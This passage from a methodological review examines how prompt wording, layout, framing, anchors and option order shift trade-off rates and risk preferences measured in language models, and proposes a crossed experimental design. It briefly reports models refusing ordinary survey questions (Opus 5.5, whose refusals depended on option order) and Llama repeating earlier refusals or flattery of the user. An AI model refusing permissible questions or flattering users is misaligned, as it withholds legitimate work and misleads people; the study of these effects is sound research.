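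Information about the user had far larger effects. Three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. An increase is reasonable, since past choices are evidence of what a user wants, but some of the resulting amounts make little sense. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini almost stopped responding to price, and its rate for club access reached HK$92,562, although no room in the study cost more than HK$3,200.

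Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, tested the same kind of choice on a much larger scale, with 28 models and 3,600 booking tasks built from 179 real hotels in New York. Five of the models took the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, so their choices gave no usable rates. For 20 of the others, Kireyev could estimate how much more the model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale. At a nightly price of $250, the formula is

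price of one point = (weight on review score / weight on log price) × $250

with both weights taken as positive. The result ran from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, a 16-fold difference. Resampling the hotel pairs gave a 95% interval of 11.7 to 23.7 for that ratio, so chance can't account for the gap between the extremes.

However, the choice of curve can change the gap a lot. If the researcher assumes that each extra dollar matters equally, rather than each extra percent, the same answers imply a 31-fold difference. The order of the models hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

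Kireyev then tested four variations of the prompt on six models. One presented the hotels in JSON, another moved the price to the top of each description, a third described the client as value-conscious, and the last had the model reason before choosing. The table gives the price of one review point in dollars, with the baseline recalculated for the tasks in this test.

| Model | Baseline | JSON | Price first | Value-conscious client | Reasoning first |
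|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70 | 43 | 98 | 215 | 37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 128 | 203 | 134 | 150 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 209 | 228 | 241 | 632 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 212 | 253 | 173 | 427 | 176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 462 | 619 | 465 | 748 | 281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 1,020 | no rate | 1,406 | 1,063 | 147 |

The two layout changes had modest effects, with shift factors of at most 1.6, except in Phi-4 Mini, which stopped responding to price when given JSON. If we treat the estimates as independent, only two of the eleven shifts are more than twice their combined standard error, both for Gemma 2 9B.

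The other two changes moved the rates far more. Mentioning a value-conscious client raised the price of a review point for all six models and tripled it for two of them. This is surprising if "value-conscious" means careful with money, but it could also mean wanting a good hotel for the price. Reasoning lowered this price for all five models tested, by a factor of 7 for Phi-4 Mini.

Even so, the order of the models stayed fairly similar across versions. The rank correlation with the baseline was at least 0.89 in the versions without reasoning, and 0.70 with reasoning. The weight on review scores was positive in every version, and the weight on price had the expected sign in all but Phi-4 Mini's JSON version, where it was close to zero. It is therefore much easier to establish what a model prefers than how many dollars the preference is worth.

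The shifts are large enough to change how some models compare with people. From published hotel studies, Kireyev estimates that people pay between nothing and about $61 for an extra review point, and concludes that even the most frugal model is above that range. This is true of the main estimates, but Gemma 2 9B falls inside the range when it reads JSON or reasons first, and so does Qwen3 4B when it reasons first. It is therefore safer to conclude that most models overpay for quality than that all of them do.

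### Gambles that recent models price almost identically every time

Some newer models are far steadier, at least on simpler questions. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount (tokens here are points in a game). The sure amount took eleven values, from 5 to 15, and the model faced each one 50 times. The switch point, which economists call the certainty equivalent, is the number of sure tokens that the model treats as worth one gamble, so it is a trade-off rate between safe and risky tokens.

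The researchers changed the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the eleven questions appeared together or separately. They also rewrote the prompt in styles that included legal language, sports commentary and crime fiction, laid the options out as tables or code, and wrote the probabilities as percentages, decimals or frequencies such as "5 in 10". The paper reports 37 such rewritings, but its appendix lists only 30. Another set of 31 versions includes the original prompt and 30 with one added sentence, such as a remark that it is Tuesday or that the user's poker group will see the answer.

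The switch point barely shifted for three of the four frontier models. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, none of the changes shifted it by more than 0.03 tokens. The largest shift for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.19 tokens, between answer formats. Claude Opus 5's switch point shifted by 1.46 tokens between joint and separate presentation, 0.95 with the order of the options, 0.91 with the added sentences, 0.86 with the rewritings and 0.43 with the answer format.

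These figures are standard deviations and maximum differences, so larger numbers mean less stability, and Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models. A caption in the appendix gives this correct reading, but a sentence in the paper mistakenly describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable than the other models". The figures for rewritings and added sentences cover only the steadiest 80% of the fitted switch points, so a zero doesn't rule out that a few unusual versions shifted a model's switch point.

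In a similar token game in the same study, the switch point of Opus 5 was 9.10. If the rates under joint and separate presentation lay on either side of that value, the shift factor would be about 1.2. That is much smaller than most of the shifts in hotel prices, yet it is large by every yardstick available here:

| Comparison for Claude Opus 5 | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Shift between joint and separate presentation | 1.46 |
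| Standard deviation for a single pass through the questions | 0.31 |
| Distance from a risk-neutral switch point | 0.40 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest of nine models | 1.34 |
| Change when Opus 5 decided for a person instead of itself | 1.10 |

The risk-neutral value in this comparison is 9.5 rather than 10 because the offers rise in whole tokens and ties go to the sure amount. Nine models differed so little in this game that changing the layout of the questions could shift Opus 5's value by more than the gap between the highest and lowest models. The layout also had a larger effect than whether the tokens went to a human, even though changing the recipient changes the decision itself.

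Opus 5.5, the next version, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. In one scenario about how much independence an AI system should have, its refusal rate fell from 89% to 1% when the sure option came before the gamble, so the order of the options determined whether a trade-off rate could be measured there.

### Would the same models be steady about lives or waiting?

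Mikaelson and colleagues also ran the token game on fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. With a few exceptions, newer and larger models were more stable, and the full-size models moved closer to risk neutrality. Their average switch point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

The researchers suspect that both trends come from models working out the expected value. A model that does this gets 10, half of 20, however the question is worded. In support of this, the early models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw the options together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

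Older models could often do the arithmetic too. Mikaelson and colleagues examined written answers from an older and a newer model in each of seven families. When a model chose the option with the lower expected value, it had usually stated that value correctly, and 11 of the 14 models stated an expected value in at least 93% of such answers. The older models more often chose against the expected value because of details in the scenario. Among answers that followed the expected value, 35% of GPT-4o's ignored the scenario altogether, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's. So the newer models may be more stable partly because they take less account of what the choice is about.

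A trade between different goods can't be calculated this way. A prompt about an hour's wait doesn't determine whether the hour is worth €20, so the model has to supply the value itself. The benchmark never tests this, because every choice in it is between a sure and a risky amount of the same good.

In some of its more realistic scenarios, a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. The models were cautious there, and changes to the prompt moved their switch points by only 1% to 6% of the scale. In others, the low outcome was a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, and the model had to judge how bad that was. In three of these, the switch points moved by 15% to 24%. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that models are stable when one rule clearly applies, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value.

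If they are right, wording could affect the rates for lives and waiting time differently. A model could follow the rule that all lives count equally and give a rate of 1 under every wording, but no equally obvious rule sets the price of an hour or a painful shock. This is a guess about current models, but comparing the two kinds of trade-off on the same models would test it.

Even in gambles for money, the rule can change with the stakes. One test used expected values from $10 to $10 million and stated them in the prompt, so the models had nothing to calculate. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but accepted about 8% less than the expected value at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the discount grew from 10% to 24%. More caution with millions may be sensible, so this isn't necessarily an artifact. But a model's steady answers about 20 tokens don't show that it applies the same rule to everything.

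### The measured shifts side by side

The table lists shift factors measured in language models. Each factor is the larger rate divided by the smaller. The table leaves out personas, appointment types and longer descriptions because they change the user's wishes or the goods. It also omits the framing gaps of 27 to 79 percentage points that Chandramouli and Gernand found, because these are choice shares without a slope.

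The largest factors come from translation and other general rewording. Hardly anyone has measured how gain-loss wording, notation, range and anchors affect a rate, so we can't conclude that they matter less. The rows also cover different goods and models, so small differences between them mean little.

| Kind of change | What changed | Models | Shift factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-loss | Selling or buying an everyday item | Qwen3-4B | 1.5 | Tak and colleagues |
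| Gain-loss, with a clearer choice | Stating who dies as well as who is saved | GPT-4o | 1.2 to 4.2 | Independent critic's replication |
| Notation | Amounts in digits or words | None | Not measured | None |
| Range | Lowest and highest stakes offered | None | Not measured | None |
| Range-related | Seeing the other gambles or not | Kimi K2.5; GPT-5 nano | 1.2; at most 1.04 | Marks and Vollberg |
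| Range-related | Seeing the other sure amounts or not | Claude Opus 5 | About 1.2 | Mikaelson and colleagues |
| Anchor, also advice | Suggested price for a T-shirt | Claude Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.2; 1.5 | Cohen and Hage-Youssef |
| Anchor, with an instruction to use it | Published human rate of loss aversion | GPT-4o; Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.7; 1.1 | Yechiam and Tarabeih |
| General rewording only | First person instead of third | Six models from 2024 | 1.0 to 6.0 | Cedro and colleagues |
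| General rewording only | Language of the prompt | Six models from 2024 | 1.1 to over 1,000 | Cedro and colleagues |
| General rewording only | Order of two hotel rooms | Three models | 1.0 to 3.3 | Reusens and colleagues |
| General rewording only | Layout of hotel descriptions | Six models | 1.0 to 1.6 | Kireyev |
| General rewording, some notation | Style, layout and form of probabilities | Three frontier models; Claude Opus 5 | 1.0; about 1.1 | Mikaelson and colleagues |
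| General change of task | Writing task around the choice | Five models | 1.55 for a typical pair of tasks, 2.47 for the extremes (ratios of utilities) | Trhlik and colleagues |

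## Which design controls reduce the shifts?

Some design controls remove an artifact by keeping its cause out of the prompt. Others keep the cause but arrange the questions so that opposite errors cancel in the average. Many only show how far the artifact moves the rate, not which version of the prompt gives the right one. The costs in the table are relative to asking about every amount in a single version of the prompt.

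| Control | What it targets | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new conversation for each question | Earlier amounts and answers | Removes them | No extra calls, but each one repeats the scenario |
| Every outcome stated in full | Guesses about what the prompt leaves out | Removes most of them | Longer prompts |
| Both option orders | A habit of choosing one position or letter | Averages it out, and reveals it if the researcher compares the orders | Twice the calls |
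| Two frames | Gain-loss wording | Reveals its effect | Twice the calls |
| Two notations | Digits, words and units | Reveals their effect | Twice the calls |
| A wide grid with logarithmic steps | Switch points beyond the last offer or between distant offers | Removes most of the error | More amounts |
| Several ranges shown to the model | Range effects | Reveals them | One set of calls per range |
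| Randomised starting values | Anchors, and the stopping rule of an adaptive search | Averages out part of the effect | Few or no extra calls |

### Fresh conversations and full descriptions

Opening a new conversation for every question is the easiest control, and it can remove a large influence. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had models choose between a standard product and a more expensive one. One test put eight other shopping problems before the question, without showing what anyone had chosen. Models picked the expensive product 49% of the time when all eight problems described practical purchases, and 74% when all eight described indulgent ones. For comparison, doubling the expensive product's price relative to the standard one lowered its share by about 15 percentage points, though in a different set of models.

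*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports another kind of carryover. With the question held fixed, Llama 3.1 tended to refuse or flatter the user again if it had done so before. Earlier factual errors had little effect.

The software that connects a user to a model may add its own instructions, even to a new conversation. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, put 18 value dilemmas to Claude Opus 4.8 through a subscription tool and through the plain programming interface. The share of answers favouring a given option differed between the two by an average of 31 percentage points, and the preferred option changed in four dilemmas. The model refused 10% of the questions through the plain interface and none through the tool. Researchers should therefore use the plain interface where possible and publish any system prompt. A rate measured this way may still not hold late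 in a long chat, where many users will ask their questions.

Stating every outcome removes another source of variation, the model's guesses about what the prompt leaves out. In the replication with GPT-4o, saying who dies as well as who is saved moved the published trade-off rates between lives 44% to 82% of the way to equality on a log scale.

Fuller descriptions can introduce their own bias if only one option gets them. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the description of the hotel club, its value fell by almost half in all three models. The two options should therefore be described in about the same detail, as they were in Won and colleagues' dilemmas.

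### When both orders make a habit look like indifference

Swapping the options in half the runs is standard practice, but averaging the results can hide a bias toward one letter or position. On one dilemma, Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs with the options in one order and in all 20 with them reversed. Each option therefore got exactly half the choices, the same result expected from a model with no preference between them. Claude Fable 5 chose the same option 93% of the time, changing its letter when the options were swapped.

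Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on all 18. An indifferent model would do this by chance on about a third of them, so a few cases are weak evidence of a preference for one letter. Won and colleagues recommend comparing the letters dilemma by dilemma, and not interpreting a result near 50% until that comparison has ruled out such a preference. On the seven dilemmas where Opus followed the content, it had fairly clear preferences.

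A model that always answers "B" accepts 50% of offers at every stake when results are averaged over both option orders, so it has no switch point, even with more data. Reusens and colleagues dropped Llama 3.2 3B from their main results because it always chose the first room.

A weaker position bias distorts the results less. Suppose the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing whichever option comes first. The average of the two orders still crosses 50% at the true switch point, but the averaged curve is only 42% as steep there as the curve without the bias. This would make a sharp switch between options look gradual. Adding a term for option order to the fitted equation, as Sun and colleagues did, recovers the true slope.

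### Frames, notations, ranges and starting values

These controls mostly measure the shifts without reducing them. If the price of an hour's wait is €10 in one frame and €40 in another, running both frames shows a fourfold shift but leaves the model just as sensitive to the wording. Varying the notation likewise measures its effect without reducing it.

Paraphrasing the prompt within one frame is a weaker test. In Trhlik and colleagues' data, paraphrasing changed far fewer country choices than a new writing task did, so a rate that stays the same under paraphrasing may still change with the frame or the task.

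Giving the model more to read is also a confounded control, because the information cards that Chandramouli and Gernand used gave the models new reasons to choose the safe option.

The grid is easier to fix, with a wide range of amounts in logarithmic steps. To check the curve, the researcher can refit it without the two lowest amounts and then without the two highest, which takes no new model calls. If the switch point moves noticeably, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Refitting can't measure how the model would respond to a wider range, because that requires prompts that show one.

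Randomising the first offer in an adaptive search averages out part of the error from the stopping rule. In the earlier example, the rising and falling searches averaged $16 and $25. Their geometric mean is the true value of $20, but only because their starting points, $5 and $80, are equally far from $20 on a log scale. Random starts between $5 and $1,000 would mostly be above $20, so they would leave an upward bias. A fixed grid avoids this error because it has no stopping rule. Irrelevant numbers are best left out of the scenario, because the tested remedies for anchoring achieved little.

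### Why the average over two frames isn't neutral

The geometric mean of the rates measured under a gain frame and a loss frame is not necessarily the model's real rate. If the two prices are €10 and €40, the mean is €20, but there may be no prompt that produces a price of €20. When offered that amount, the model usually accepts under one wording and refuses under the other.

If the option in one position gets a fixed advantage, averaging over both option orders cancels it, because each option gets the advantage once. Averaging over gain and loss frames lacks this justification, because the two wordings may not shift the rate equally far in opposite directions from a correct value, and there may be no correct value between them.

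The mean also depends on which frames the researcher wrote. Adding a second loss wording that also gives €40 raises the mean from €20 to about €25. Averaging doesn't remove a fault that all the frames share. For example, if every version asks whether the traveller should agree to something, a general reluctance to agree raises every price.

Averaging the rates from two frames can give a poor estimate if one frame is unclear. In the test on lives, GPT-4o's two rates between Japan and the United States were 6.2 and 1.7, with a geometric mean of about 3.2. If the model read the original prompt as a question about news, that mean combines answers to two different questions, and the rate from the wording that states who dies is a better estimate.

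A mean rate across frames is still a useful summary of a stated set of prompts, as long as the individual rates appear beside it.

### Asking for several estimates at once

People sometimes estimate more accurately when they average several of their own guesses. The November 2026 paper *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* tested a version of this on language models. The model gives five estimates in one answer, with a weight for each, and the researcher takes the weighted average. All the tasks asked for factual estimates or probabilities, so none measured a trade-off rate.

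The main experiment included 45 preregistered tests on five model configurations, and some of the tests compared single with multiple estimates. Only 11 tests confirmed an effect in a particular direction, and one effect was clearly larger than the minimum size the study had set in advance. That effect was harmful, because after being told that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120b gave it a probability about 10 points further from 100% when it made five estimates than when it made one.

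Using five estimates instead of one reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B but increased it in gpt-oss-120b. Each question came with an irrelevant number, which was the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on that number fell from 0.95 to 0.34, which corresponds to a drop in the shift factor between the high and low anchors from about 2.2 to 1.3. For gpt-oss-120b, the weight rose from 0.04 to 0.20, and the factor from 1.03 to 1.17.

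A follow-up with four models compared ways of answering on two tasks. One was the framing problem described earlier, about two groups' success or failure rates. In the other, the model had to update a probability given new evidence. All figures are in percentage points.

| How the model answered | Gap between the frames | Error when updating a probability |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.2 | 5.1 |
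| Several estimates without weights | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Several estimates with weights | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| Working through the arithmetic first | 0.0 | 0.8 |

A control that reduces one problem can make the measurement worse. Asking for several estimates narrowed the framing gap but made the other answers less accurate. When the study replaced the usual 0 to 100 response scale with one from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, models copied numbers from the prompt much less often, but their errors grew by 7 to 12 points.

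Working through the arithmetic did best on both tasks, but the details of the instruction mattered. In a smaller experiment, a template that made the model start from a background figure and then adjust it cut the framing gap from 22 to 11 points for Nemotron 3.5 but increased it from 13 to 33 for GPT-4o mini.

The success of the arithmetic instruction probably won't carry over to value trade-offs, which have no correct answer to calculate.

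### Do larger models and prompted reasoning help?

Newer and larger models were steadier in the token gambles described earlier, where expected value gives a rule for choosing. In their September 2026 shopping study, Sun and colleagues found no such pattern in choices that depend on taste. They showed 12 models products with descriptions that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the description suggested a treat as when it suggested a practical purchase.

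Much of that may be sensible, because a user who wants a treat has told the model something about their wishes. The cleanest comparison is between a gift card and a bank account, since the user kept any unspent money in both cases. Paying with the gift card still raised the share of expensive choices by 36%.

Larger models weren't reliably less affected by these descriptions. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. Turning on reasoning in the four Qwen models didn't reduce the effect either, and increased it in two. These effects are on choice shares rather than prices, but reasoning also shifted the prices of inconvenience that Cedro and colleagues measured.

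Reasoning seems more useful for reducing a model's tendency to choose the same letter when the options are swapped. Opus 4.8 gave the same letter in both orders on 61% of dilemmas through the subscription tool, 39% through the plain interface, and 22% with reasoning enabled. But even with reasoning enabled at the maximum setting, Opus reasoned on only 18% of the Korean prompts. In a later comparison, it reasoned on 21% of the Korean prompts and 78% of their English translations. A study of reasoning should therefore record how often the model reasoned.

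A re-test of a well-known claim shows that results from a single prompt can easily mislead. The claim came from Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who reported in 2025 that the reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, meaning it more often endorsed sacrificing one person to save several. They used the trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five, and the footbridge dilemma, where stopping the trolley requires pushing someone in front of it.

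*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with four models and four prompts. The original prompt named the dilemma without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" One variation swapped the order of "yes" and "no", another described the situation in full, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the number of "yes" answers out of 100.

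| Dilemma and model | Original | Answers swapped | Full description | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley, GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
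| Footbridge, o3-mini (reasoning) | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge, o3 (reasoning) | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

On the trolley problem, the apparent effect of reasoning came from the prompt. GPT-4o gave no clear answer to the original question 69% of the time, but it always said yes when given a full description. Dropping the unclear answers would not have removed this difference, because only 45% of the clear answers were yes. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made the models more consistent across prompts, not more utilitarian.

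The claim partly holds for the footbridge. With a full description, the two reasoning models answered yes 71% and 43% of the time, and the other two never did. GPT-4o mini's jump to 92% in the "permissible" version isn't necessarily inconsistent, because an act can be permissible without being advisable. The number of lives at stake never changed, so none of these figures gives a trade-off rate.

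### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can train the model to stop giving inconsistent answers instead of correcting for them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tried this in October 2026 on six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families (*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*). In each prompt, they described a case, such as a student who might drop out, and asked the model for the probability of the event and a decision.

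Suppose that unnecessary support for the student costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. Acting has the lower expected cost if the probability of dropping out is above

100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

This threshold implies a trade-off rate in which one missed dropout counts as much as ten unnecessary interventions. Yamin and colleagues worded the same threshold in eight ways. In the averted-loss version, an intervention costs 100 and prevents a loss of 1,100. In the insurance version, a premium of 100 buys a payout of 1,100. In the bet version, the user stakes 100 to win 1,000. The other five versions used a trading contract, a contingency fee, the sale of an asset, and two statements about the relative size of costs or rewards.

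Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Training on short answers reduced these errors in every model. It worked almost as well in unfamiliar subject areas, but less well for unfamiliar wordings. When the training data left out a whole type of wording, such as both the bet and the trading contract, 16% to 43% of decisions were still wrong.

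Training on written reasoning reduced errors to below 2% for three of the six models on familiar wordings. Before training, the same three models made only 5% to 8% of decisions wrongly when prompted to reason. On an unfamiliar type of wording, three of the six models made worse decisions after training than with prompted reasoning alone.

Yamin and colleagues report error rates, not the probability at which each model switched under each wording, so it is unclear how far apart the switch points for insurance and bets were before or after training.

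One objection is that training changes the model instead of improving the measurement. In this experiment, the prompt supplied the costs and the training taught models to apply them. That is a sensible goal for an assistant that should carry out its user's priorities, but it doesn't measure the model's own trade-off rate. If a model priced an hour at €10 in one frame and €40 in the other, and a developer trained it to answer €20 in both, the consistent €20 would come from the developer. It would not show that the original model valued the hour at €20.

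The training also imposes risk neutrality, because the insurance and bet wordings are equivalent only for someone who cares solely about the average outcome. Buying insurance reduces the spread of possible outcomes, while taking a bet increases it. A cautious person could therefore reasonably insure at a probability of 8% and refuse the bet at 12%, but the training would count both decisions as errors.

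Anyone deploying a trained model should measure its rates again, using wordings that were not in the training data. The results would apply only to the trained model, so they could not replace a measurement of the model before training.

### A crossed protocol for one trade-off

A researcher can measure how much each feature of the question matters by combining every version of each feature with every version of the others. For example, a traveller might choose between leaving on time and waiting an hour to receive €x. Every prompt describes what happens under both options, and each question starts a new conversation.

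| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Frame | The traveller gains €x by waiting; or already has a credit of €x and loses it by leaving on time |
| Notation | The offer is in digits; or in words |
| Range | A computer picks the offer at random from €2 to €200; from €2 to €1,000; or from €2 to €5,000 |
| Starting value | The first amount the computer picked that day was €5; or €125 |
| Option order | Waiting comes first; or leaving comes first |

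The prompt has to state the range and the starting value because the model can't see any other questions. The computer picks both at random, so neither is evidence of what an hour is worth.

There are 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, or cells. Each cell uses the same 12 offers, spaced roughly evenly on a log scale: €2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 16, 25, 37, 57, 87, 132 and 200. Because the offers are the same, any difference between the ranges must come from the model's answers and not from the curve fitting. With 10 answers per offer, the experiment takes 48 × 12 × 10 = 5,760 calls.

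The calls should run in random order, because a model can change during the experiment. Himmelreich put the original trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o twice, nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. On a curve with a slope of 2, a change this large would mean a shift factor of about 1.6. If the gain frame ran one week and the loss frame the next, such a change would look like a framing effect. Refusals should have their own column in the data, since counting them as "leave on time" would raise the measured price.

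The researcher then fits all the answers together:

log-odds of waiting = b1 (ln x − ln s)

ln s = m + fF + nN + rR + aA + oO

Here s is the switch point in a cell and b1 is the slope. F is −½ for the gain frame and +½ for the loss frame, and N, A and O code the notation, starting value and option order in the same way. R is −½, 0 or +½ for the three ranges. The shift factor between the frames is exp(f), and the shift factor from the narrowest range to the widest is exp(r). The geometric mean of the switch points over all 48 cells is exp(m). If the slope differs between cells, the first equation needs a separate b1 for each cell.

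The frame's shift factor is also easy to calculate by hand. It is the geometric mean of the 24 switch points under loss wording divided by the geometric mean of the 24 under gain wording. Both groups contain the same mix of notations, ranges, starting values and orders, so those features can't cause a difference between the groups.

*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) uses the same principle in a smaller test on Gemma 4. The prompt contained two notes, one recommending "Agile" and the other "Waterfall". The study varied which note was labelled as recent and which came first, giving four versions. To measure the effect of the label, it compared the two versions where the "Waterfall" note was labelled recent with the two where it was labelled old. Any built-in preference for either word is present in all four versions, so it cancels out.

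Suppose the results for the traveller are as follows.

| Feature | Shift factor |
|---|---|
| Loss frame ÷ gain frame | 2.0 |
| Words ÷ digits | 1.05 |
| Widest range ÷ narrowest | 1.4 |
| High starting value ÷ low | 1.3 |
| Waiting second ÷ waiting first | 1.5 |

If the geometric mean is €20 and the effects multiply, the switch point is about €8 in the lowest cell and €48 in the highest, a sixfold difference that reporting only the mean would hide. The typical spread (the geometric standard deviation) is a factor of 1.56. The frame accounts for about 60% of the variance in the log rates and the notation for almost none, so further work should concentrate on the frame. The starting values differ by a factor of 25 and shift the rate by a factor of 1.3, which corresponds to an anchor weight of 0.08.

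With a slope of 2, random error in this design is about 9% for the shift factor between frames and 4% for the overall mean, both at 95% confidence. The estimate for a single cell is much less certain, with a standard error of about 15%, so the raw spread between cells would be slightly too large. Subtracting the variance due to random error from the variance of the log switch points corrects this. Yamin and colleagues made a similar correction when measuring how far payoffs changed a model's stated probabilities.

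The effects of frame and order may not simply multiply. The frame might shift the rate by a factor of 3 when waiting comes first and by 1.33 when it comes second, which also gives 2.0 overall. The full design can detect this, and a report should then give both factors.

Repeating a question helps only if the answers vary. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on pairs of yes-or-no questions and found that the model's answer probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs in one version of the test. A model like that might refuse €16 every time and accept €25 every time. Asking ten more times at each amount would add nothing, but offering €18, €20 and €22 would narrow down the amount at which it switches to accepting.

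### Getting by with fewer calls

Testing one model on one trade-off takes a manageable 5,760 short calls, but testing ten models on 20 trade-offs takes more than 1.1 million. A fractional design reduces the number of calls by running a balanced subset of the cells.

One option is to label the versions of the four two-version features "first" and "second", and keep only the cells with an even number of "seconds". This leaves 24 cells and 2,880 calls. Each version of a feature still appears equally often with each version of every other feature, and the random error in the frame's shift factor rises only from about 9% to 12%. But some combined effects can no longer be told apart. For example, a frame that matters more in digits than in words would produce the same data as a starting value that matters more in one option order than in the other.

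Dropping the middle range avoids this problem and saves more calls. Each of the five features then has two versions, which makes 32 cells. Keeping only the cells that use the second version of an even number of features leaves 16, which need 1,920 calls, a third of the original number. This design can estimate the effect of each feature and the interaction between each pair separately, provided that interactions among three or more features are small. The random error in each shift factor is about 15%. With only two ranges, the researcher can no longer tell whether the effect of the range levels off.

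Cutting the number of offers is riskier than taking fewer answers per offer. If the switch point is €20 and the slope is 2, six of the twelve offers, those from €7 to €57, provide 86% of the information about the switch point. But the switch points in the example ran from €8 to €48, so a grid of only those six offers would barely reach past the extreme cells, which show how far the rate can move.

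If the model sees all 12 offers in one list, their order matters too, and there are about 479 million possible orders. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) handled this for ten options with a Williams square, a set of ten orders in which each option appears once in every position and immediately follows every other option exactly once. The same design for 12 offers would need 12 orders.
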